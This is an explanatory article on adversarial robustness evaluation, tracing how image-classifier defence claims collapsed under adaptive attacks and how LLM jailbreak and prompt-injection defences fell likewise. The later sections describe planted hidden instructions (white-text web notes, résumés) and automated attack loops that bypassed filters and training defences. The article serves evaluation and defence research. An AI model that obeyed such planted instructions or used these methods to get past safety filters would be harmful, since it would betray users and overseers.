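# Why adversarial robustness scores fall as attackers get stronger

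## What does an adversarial robustness score measure?

An adversarial robustness score is the share of test cases in which a machine-learning system withstood deliberate attempts to make it fail. Researchers publish such scores for image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture, and for language models and agents (language models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account). The system under test is the *target*. The *attacker* is the person, algorithm or other model that searches for inputs that make the target fail. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is one minus the score, so a target with a robustness score of 95% has an ASR of 5%.

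Testers use attackers because random trials almost never find a rare failure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. An attacker searches for the failure deliberately, so the result depends on how well the attacker searches.

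### Three kinds of attack

The classic attack on an image classifier is the adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes it as an input with a small change, chosen to be as damaging as possible, that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the standard illustration, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon. The pattern is too weak for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. The change doesn't have to be invisible, though. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that an input is adversarial if someone designed it to cause a mistake.

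A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to write the word "hibiscus", and a user gets it to write the word by asking for a story set in a flower shop. That request is a jailbreak, even though the word is harmless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "hibiscus" to show that a tester can define failure exactly and still measure nothing relevant to safety.

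Prompt injection exploits the way applications join text from several sources into a single prompt. An attacker plants instructions in that text to override the ones the model should follow. In the indirect form, the planted instructions are in content the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023) quotes the programmer Simon Willison on a harmless case. Mark Riedl, an academic, added a note to his profile page in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Bing's AI search then described him as one.

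People now do this for gain. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that an automated detector flagged hidden instructions in 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, about 1%. The detector's precision in validation was 86.1%, so some of those flags are probably false, but the study treats the total as a lower bound.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which a third party works against the user's intent.

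### Threat models, access and adaptation

A robustness score means little without a *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, what it knows, what it may change and what resources it may use. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon.

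For images, a common threat model lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. This limit is artificial, since real attackers need not respect it, but it is exact. Language has no equally natural limit. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that a threat model for jailbreaks should specify a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests to draw test cases from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Those conditions should include the number of attempts, because a model that samples its answers at random may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

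The attacker's access to the model matters a great deal, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker can see the model's architecture, parameters, internal states and gradients, which show how the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. A black-box attacker with scores can only submit inputs and see the numbers the model assigns to each possible label or next word. A black-box attacker with outputs sees only the final label or text, as an ordinary user does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds a "gray-box" range for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters.

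A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse doesn't hold. Carlini and colleagues say testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, whatever the level of access. Security researchers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. It allows a defence to keep a key or a fresh random number secret, but not its design.

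The last distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack is fixed before the attacker sees the defence being tested. The usual example for language models is a published set of jailbreak prompts that testers replay against each new defence. Nasr and colleagues object that such prompts worked against an earlier model when they were published, which is weak evidence about a newer defence.

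An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence being tested. Running a generic search algorithm on its default settings is a borderline case, because it produces new inputs for each target but the method isn't tailored to the defence. Carlini and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both consider this inadequate.

A defence can defeat a search method without removing the adversarial examples it is meant to find. Many attacks on classifiers follow the gradient. If a defence flattens or scrambles the gradient, these attacks stall and the classifier looks robust. An attacker who knows this can estimate the gradient by querying the model, or optimise a different quantity, and find the adversarial examples that the first attacks missed. An attack's strength therefore depends on the defence it is meant to evaluate, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*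 (2022) points out.

### Why the measured score can only flatter

The dependence on the attacker has a definite direction, and a little notation makes this clear. Take *n* test cases and a threat model. Let *A* be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and *S* the smaller set that the testers actually ran. Write *r*(*i*, *a*) = 1 if the target resists attack *a* on case *i*, and 0 if it fails. A case survives a set of attacks only if *r* equals 1 for every attack in the set, which is to say, if the minimum of *r* over the set is 1. Then:

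True robustness: *R*(*A*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min { *r*(*i*, *a*) : *a* in *A* }

Measured robustness: *R*(*S*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min { *r*(*i*, *a*) : *a* in *S* }

Every attack in *S* is also in *A*, so any case that survives all of *A* must survive all of *S*. Hence *R*(*A*) ≤ *R*(*S*), so the measured score equals or overstates the true one.

The same reasoning applies to adding a new attack *b* to *S*. The minimum for each case stays the same or falls, so *R*(*S* ∪ {*b*}) ≤ *R*(*S*). The score drops by the share of cases that *b* breaks and no attack in *S* had broken.

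This assumes that the cases and the target stay the same. The attacks also have to stay within the threat model, since an attack that exceeds ε can break cases that no permitted attack would. Finally, the person, rule or model that judges whether an attack succeeded has to be right, because a judge that mistakes harmless answers for failures can push the measured score below the true one.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made the same point in terms of risk, where the inequality is reversed. They write *L* for the model's expected loss under the worst permitted input, and *L̂* for its expected loss under the inputs a particular attacker finds. *L̂* can't exceed *L*, and they call the difference, *L* − *L̂*, the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. They contrast *L̂* with ordinary test error, which is an unbiased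 estimate of the error on new data. A bigger test set reduces the sampling error but not the gap due to weak attacks, and a confidence interval around the score doesn't account for that gap.

True robustness is usually unknown, because nobody can run every permitted attack. Occasionally, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one such classifier of handwritten digits. Its creators had reported a robustness of 96.38%. Croce and Hein's suite of four attacks, AutoAttack, lowered that to 93.96%, and the proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Most targets have no useful lower bound, and for them the measured score is only an upper bound on true robustness.

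### Taking the worst attack case by case

The formula for measured robustness takes the minimum across attacks within each case, then averages over the cases. Computing an average score for each attack and reporting the lowest gives a figure that is at least as high, and sometimes much higher.

Here is an invented example with ten cases and three attacks, where ✗ marks a case that the attack breaks.

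| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | | | | 70% |
| B | | | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | 70% |
| C | | | | | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | 70% |
| Any of the three | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | 20% |

Each attack alone leaves 70% of the cases unbroken, so the lowest single score and the average are both 70%. But only cases 9 and 10 survive all three attacks. Adding the attacks one at a time gives a combined score of 70%, then 40%, then 20%. C adds only two new breaks because B had already broken case 6. With the same separate scores, the combined score could have been as high as 70%, if all three attacks had broken the same three cases, or as low as 10%, if no two attacks had broken the same case.

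The same table shows that "attack success rate" (ASR) is ambiguous. The attacker made 30 runs and 9 of them worked, which is 30%. The attacker also achieved the goal in 8 of the 10 cases, which is 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published ASRs generally count goals, despite the name. Counting goals makes sense when the attacker can try all three attacks on a case and keep whichever works. If the attacker gets only one blind attempt per case, the right robustness score is 70%. The threat model has to specify which of these attackers the score is about.

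Real suites behave like the invented one, to varying degrees. Croce and Hein count an image as broken if any of their four attacks succeeds. Images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack also count as broken, so its score can't exceed its ordinary accuracy. One of their targets, a defence published by Xiao and colleagues in 2020, had an ordinary accuracy of 79.28%. Its accuracy was 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% under the four attacks separately, and 18.50% under all four together. The third attack had no effect. The fourth, which was the most effective, was the only one that doesn't use gradients, which suggests that the others were relying on misleading gradients.

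For a classifier by Carmon and colleagues, however, the strongest single attack left 59.54% accuracy and the whole suite left 59.53%. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the score from the strongest single attack is often very close to the case-by-case score, but still recommend case-by-case scoring. That seems right to me, because we can only know the two scores are close after computing both.

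### Score decay

*Score decay* is a fall in the measured robustness of an unchanged target when testers use later or stronger attacks. In the notation above, *S* grows or improves while *R*(*A*) stays the same. The score falls because the later test overstates the target's robustness by less than the first test did.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, attacked 45 top defences from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, with two new automatically assembled suites that were not tuned to any defence. For 29 of the 45, they obtained a stronger evaluation than the best one known until then, meaning a lower robustness score for the same classifier. RobustBench's scores come from AutoAttack, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for robustness benchmarking. Using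 a good standard suite therefore does not prevent scores from falling later.

If a new test suite keeps all the old attacks, an unchanged target's score can only fall or stay the same. The score may rise if testers replace the old suite entirely, simply because they dropped an attack that used to work.

A change in the target is one of two things that people confuse with score decay. A provider may retrain a model, rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text), add a filter or change how the model samples its answers, all without renaming the product. True robustness may then rise or fall, so a lower score may mean that the system really did get worse. To tell this apart from decay, testers need to run the same attacks on the old and new versions.

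The other is a suite that newer targets have learned to pass. The attacks stay fixed while the targets change, and scores go up. Suppose a developer trains the next version of the invented target on the exact inputs of attack A, and the new version resists all of them. On a suite of only those inputs, the score rises from 70% to 100%. If a light rewording of the same inputs still breaks cases 1 to 3, and B and C work as before, an attacker can still break eight cases out of ten. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a classifier's defence only on the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate its robustness, even if that attack was once the strongest available. Such a target is also a good candidate for score decay later, because its measured score is now further from the true one.

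## How did the claims for image-classifier defences fall?

Most of the defences that researchers re-tested between 2017 and 2020 lost much of their claimed robustness to attacks designed specifically for them. Three re-evaluations, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, covered 32 defences in total, including one for speech recognition. Only two kept their claimed scores. Both were forms of adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images.

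Most of these tests use small pictures. MNIST is a set of 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object, and CIFAR-100 is a similar set with a hundred kinds. ImageNet has larger photographs. Researchers report the robustness score as *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 (written as 0.031 in some papers), which means the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

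### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 several groups had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten methods in the first seven papers that proposed such detectors. They first used a strong generic attack, with an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. Even against this attacker, six of the ten did much worse than their papers had suggested. Carlini and Wagner then adapted the attack to each detector, and it evaded all ten. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

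The study reports detection rates and how much the attacks changed the images, so its figures don't translate directly into robust accuracy. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger generic attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, but also flagged 28% of ordinary images. The adapted attack defeated it completely. The attacker had to change the images about a third more than without the detector, but they still looked identical to the originals.

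Another detector, by Feinman and colleagues, runs an image through the network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time, and flags the image if the answers vary. On MNIST it caught 96% of simple attacks while flagging under 1% of ordinary images. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack, because the quantity their search was minimising varied too much in size for the search to make progress. They replaced it with one that rewarded fooling many random versions of the network at once, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have published a 60% detection rate for a detector that an attacker could nearly always evade. They still considered it the best of the ten detectors, because on CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes five times as large, though still invisible.

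Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel's method worked on MNIST because the border pixels of real digits are nearly always exactly zero, and standard attacks change them. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the method found no difference between attacked and ordinary images in that dataset.

### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) targeted all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two defences with provable guarantees, which a later section covers, and one that claimed only black-box security.

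Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Six of those seven fell completely and one partly, all under the threat models in their own papers. The partial case was Defense-GAN, where the attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits. Three of the others show the scale of the falls:

| Defence | What it did to the image | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
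| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | "Purified" it with a model that generates images | 46% | 9% |
| Randomisation (ImageNet) | Resized and padded it at random | 32.8% | 0% |

The randomisation paper had considered an attack over many more random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one.

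### Gradient masking in one dimension

Researchers call this effect *gradient masking*, and a toy example with a single number shows how it works. Let the input *x* lie between 0 and 1, and let the classifier compute a margin *m*(*x*) = 0.6 − *x*. The label is right while the margin is above zero, so every *x* from 0.6 to 1 is a harmful input. The attacker starts from the clean input 0.05 and may submit any number from 0 to 1. At each step the attack reads the slope of the margin and moves downhill:

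new *x* = old *x* − 0.25 × slope

The slope is −1 everywhere, so *x* rises by 0.25 a step and the attack succeeds at the third step.

Now the defender rounds *x* down to the nearest tenth before classifying it. The margin becomes *M*(*x*) = 0.6 − ⌊10*x*⌋/10, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Its graph is a staircase. The slope is zero at the attacker's position, 0.05, so the formula returns the same *x* every time.

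| Step | *x*, no defence | Margin | *x*, with rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.20 (broken) | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The tester records that the target resisted, so the robustness score on this case rises from 0% to 100%. But the harmful inputs have not changed, because the rounded margin is still zero or below for every *x* from 0.6 to 1. A few random guesses would find one in this toy example, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and guessing in that many dimensions is nearly hopeless. A tester who relies on the gradient may therefore never discover that the harmful inputs remain.

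An attacker can get round the staircase in several ways. One is to run the real defence to get the margin, but ignore the rounding when computing the slope. The slope is then −1 again, and in three steps *x* reaches 0.80, where the defended classifier fails. Athalye and colleagues used this method against PixelDefend and against thermometer encoding, which is a staircase much like the toy one. The attacker can also ignore the gradient and compare outputs at two well-separated points. *M*(0.05) is 0.6 and *M*(0.25) is 0.4, so the average slope between them is −1. Or the attacker can solve the problem for the undefended classifier and submit the answer, 0.80, to the defended one.

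Defences that use randomness require a different attack, because the gradient changes with each run and no single run gives a useful direction. Averaging the gradient over many runs does give one, and this method broke randomised resizing. A last group of defences passes the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. The attacker can sometimes avoid this by searching over a different set of variables for which the gradient is usable.

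Masking often shows in a paper's own results. A black-box attack should never do better than a white-box one, but one did against thermometer encoding. Adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack cut it only to 80%. Athalye and colleagues list other signs, such as a single-step attack beating a many-step one, or an attack failing on some images even with no limit on the size of its changes. These checks are useful but may not catch every case of masking.

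### Why adversarial training held up

The two ICLR defences that kept their scores both train on adversarial examples. One of them, by Na and colleagues, had made a weak claim to begin with, about 16% at half the usual ε. The important one is the method of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They write the goal of training as a contest between two optimisations:

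min over θ of E [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, *x* for an image with correct label *y*, *S* for the set of permitted changes δ, and *L* for the loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. E is the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation.

In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the algorithm starts at a random permitted change and takes several steps in the direction that raises the loss, clipping the result back inside ε after each step. This attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The algorithm then updates the parameters to help the classifier label the attacked images correctly, and runs the attack against the updated classifier on the next batch. Some earlier adversarial training used a one-step attack,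 which takes less computation but approximates the inner maximum much less accurately.

Mądry and colleagues claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and over 89% on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 model in 2018 and measured 47% robust accuracy. In 2020 Croce and Hein lowered a reported figure by three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, while other defences were losing thirty points.

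One reason is that the method leaves the gradient intact, so the attack used for testing could follow it to search for images that fool the classifier. Mądry and colleagues also checked whether the search was missing stronger attacks. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which has turned out to be roughly right for their model. They also published the models and invited others to break them. Their claim was modest too. The classifier gets 87.14% of unattacked images right, and they acknowledged that an attacker could make it misclassify nearly half of those.

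However, the protection from adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training. The thermometer-encoded classifier in the table above was also trained this way, but the encoding weakened the training attack. Its true robustness was at most 30%, compared with 47% for plain adversarial training. Adversarial training also gives only limited protection against kinds of change that the training attack didn't make.

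### Thirteen defences that had tested themselves, 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences whose authors had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in the 2017 study to a third in the 2018 one, and to nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were therefore sound, they picked thirteen from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) that each illustrated a distinct idea, and reported on all thirteen.

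"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) describes attacks that circumvented all thirteen defences it examined. Most of the defended models ended up no more robust than a comparable model without the defence. Twelve of the thirteen teams that had proposed the defences replied and confirmed the results.

One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately makes the network's output change abruptly so that its gradients are useless to an attacker. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, when combined with adversarial training, was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image. The accuracy of another defence, based on error-correcting codes, fell from 57% to under 5%. The original score was inflated by a numerically unstable chain of logarithms in the code. The defence's paper had also reported nearly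 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which should have been a warning, because when pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit lets an attacker turn every image the same flat grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

The third example, *ensemble diversity*, trains several networks to disagree in their less likely answers. Its authors claimed 48.4% at ε = 0.01, using attacks of only ten steps. Nothing about the defence obviously masks gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues mostly just ran the attack properly:

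- Tripling the step size took accuracy from 48% to 26%.
- With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%.
- Three attempts per image brought it to 7%.
- A different algorithm, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, brought it to 5%, and repeating that one brought it to 0%.

A tester could have stopped at any of these points and published the number in good faith.

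A few defences' scores fell only partway. *Mixup inference*, which blends the input with other images, dropped from about 57% to 43.9%, but the underlying model scores 42.5% without it, so the defence added almost nothing. The most credible of these defences was *asymmetrical adversarial training*, which uses adversarially trained detectors and which Tramèr and colleagues initially expected to resist their attacks. The attack in the original paper tried to fool all the detectors when fooling one was enough, so it wasted much of the change it was allowed to make to the image. A better-aimed attack lowered one version's score from 30% to 11% and the other's from 55% to 37%.

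Breaking these defences required no new attack techniques. Developers had usually tested their defences with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without working out how their own might fail. This is harder to fix than a lack of testing, because a paper can report an adaptive attack and still overstate the defence's robustness by fifty points.

### AutoAttack as a standard attacker

One response was to take the choice of attack away from the defender. Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines got their evaluations wrong, and they attributed the errors to the need to re-tune attacks for every defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the user doesn't have to tune them.

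Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and a poor choice can ruin the attack. The new version starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, returning to the best point found so far. The attack can also fail if a classifier multiplies all its internal scores by a large constant. This doesn't change the classifier's answers, but it makes the usual loss so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein designed a loss that such rescaling doesn't affect. On a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues, which had 81.30% accuracy with no attack, the improved PGD left 79.67% with the usual loss and 41.16% with the new one.

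AutoAttack would have caught many of the earlier mistakes. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components, and for 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Several defences reported as more robust than Mądry and colleagues' model proved less robust.

A good AutoAttack score doesn't prove that a defence is robust, and Croce and Hein describe the suite as a minimal test. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, the defence by Xiao and colleagues, to 18.50%, while the hand-made attack reduced it to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own attacks on four defences that both teams had tested. On two of them, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while their own attacks succeeded completely. They also point out that AutoAttack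 can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject inputs.

Their general argument is that for any given attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. The same is true of a fixed suite of attacks, and it can happen unintentionally. If researchers try many designs and keep the ones that score well on AutoAttack, they will keep some that resist only its four algorithms, alongside robust ones. Liu and colleagues note that the RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack accuracy, which partly accounts for this problem.

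### "Ensemble everything everywhere", 2024

In August 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that seemed to avoid the old problems. The classifier receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, makes a prediction from many of its internal layers, and combines these predictions with a voting rule called CrossMax, which limits how much any one layer can sway the result. It needs no adversarial training and did well against AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced changes that looked like the attacker's target class, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Earlier researchers had seen this in models that really were robust.

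Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its public code and re-tested it at ε = 8/255. They first checked the original attack with a test by Zimmermann and colleagues. The tester retrains the classifier's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. An attack that can't find this example is too weak to evaluate the defence. The original attack passed only 60% of the time.

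They then built up a stronger attack in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also average over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
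| Best of this and a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 test images, so they could be off by several points, but the falls are far larger than that. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search, which means the voting rule had been masking the gradient. Interpretable changes were poor evidence of robustness. All the techniques already existed, and Zhang and colleagues say that breaking a defence is now mainly a matter of applying known methods rigorously. That makes it a natural task for AI agents, which a later section covers.

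The first version of their own report, though, wrongly put the defence's robust accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort tried to reproduce the attack, got inconsistent results and found a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach about 16/255 after two rounds, 31/255 after four, and as much as 160/255 overall. Changes that large were outside the threat model, so the result did not measure robustness at 8/255. The team acknowledged the error in December 2024 and published the corrected figures above.

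Zhang and colleagues now warn that "adaptive evaluations can contain their own bugs". They recommend saving the final attacked images to disk and checking them with a separate script that otherwise uses only the original images and the original defence. This seems an easy precaution for any test. Testers tend to look for errors when an attack fails, so they can miss them when it succeeds, as it did here.

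### Robust accuracy since then

Fort disputes how weak the defence is. In January 2025 he reported that a stronger version, which combines all 54 layers of its network, had a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 against attacks that stayed within the limit. This doesn't contradict the 13.6% that Zhang and colleagues found, because they attacked a different model. But Fort was attacking his own defence, and the history above suggests that figures obtained this way usually come down.

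The best adversarially trained models do much better than this. Zhang and colleagues say the defence's original claims, 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, would have been near or above the best known results, so the record in late 2024 was roughly at those levels or lower. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and the best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests reached 59.53%. Robustness has improved, but even a model scoring 72% would get more than a quarter of the images wrong under attack, on a task where ordinary classifiers reach 95% accuracy when not attacked. AutoAttack was still the usual test in 2026, so these figures remain upper bounds.

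Fort also questions whether all of these breaks are failures. He showed a lecture audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images, a house that the classifier labelled a road and a sea that it labelled a mountain. Most people agreed with the classifier when choosing from a short list of labels. Two images and a short list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their attacked images looked like the wrong class. But if such cases are common, perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 is the wrong goal for pictures this small, because some permitted changes alter what people see in them.

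## Did defences for language models fall in the same way?

Defences for language models largely fell in the same way. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. The study was later published at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference. Two team members, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the image-classifier re-tests.

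One difference was that image defences fell to algorithms that anyone could re-run, whereas the most reliable attackers of language models in 2025 were still people. This makes language model defences harder to test, and the tests harder for others to repeat.

### How the twelve defences work

*Prompting* defences change the text around the untrusted content, not the model. Spotlighting adds special markers so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model focused on it. RPO, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, uses an algorithm to find a defensive prompt that blocks a collection of known attacks.

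*Training* defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. StruQ and Meta SecAlign do this for prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers does it for jailbreaks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) take an ordinary request with some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish, and insert an unrelated question into the data. They train the model to prefer the answer to the real request over the answer to the inserted question. In an earlier version of the method, the inserted question always came at the end, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it was the user's own. Meta SecAlign therefore puts about half of the insertions at the start.

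*Filters* are separate classifiers that read the model's input or output and block anything that looks like an attack. Nasr and colleagues tested four: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, while Model Armor is proprietary.

*Hidden checks* rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably redirected it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral summarising task in place of the user's request. If any tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to the untrusted content.

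*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) argues that all four types of prompt-injection defence share a weakness. Each depends on whether the untrusted text looks or behaves like a known injection, and none checks whether the agent's next action follows from what the user asked for. The attacker writes that text and can keep rewording it until the defence no longer recognises it. This affects the score much as gradient masking does, because a test that uses familiar wording doesn't find the harmful inputs.

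### How the attackers search

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses those to update how it proposes the next ones. The researchers ran the loop with four types of attacker.

The gradient attacker comes from the work on images. Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed very slightly, so the algorithm computes a gradient as if tokens were continuous, then swaps in real tokens close to the result. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to choose about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used GCG only against RPO.

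In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker is a language model. It sends a candidate input, gets back the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions on each test case, training adjusts the attacker's weights to favour whatever scored well.

The search attacker keeps its weights fixed and improves its collection of candidates instead. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a sample of past attempts and their results, then writes eight new variants. A second model grades each one from 1 to 10, and a database keeps the best candidates of various lengths and styles. The attacker needs the grades because a record of success or failure wouldn't show which failed attempts had come close.

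Human attackers go through the same steps by trial and error. They write an input, watch what the agent does, keep what works and revise it.

Automated scoring can be misleading. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. A higher score obtained this way doesn't show whether the defence works, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

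The result also depends on the attacker's computing budget. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's score stayed low early in training, then rose quickly once a few candidate attacks had partly worked. A tester with less computing power could have stopped before the rise and reported that the defence held.

### Results for the twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich. It gives an agent an everyday task, such as managing a calendar, but the content the agent reads contains a planted instruction to do something else. They ran the adaptive attacks on 80 of the benchmark's cases. For jailbreaks, they used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

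The AgentDojo rows in the table use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model unless another model is listed. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Type | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO (HarmBench) | Prompting | Not stated | 98% |
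| Circuit Breakers (HarmBench) | Training | Not stated | 100% |
| StruQ (its own benchmark) | Training | Not stated | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign (its own model) | Training | 2% (developers' figure) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Data Sentinel (its own benchmark) | Hidden check | Near zero (developers' figure) | Bypassed in every case |
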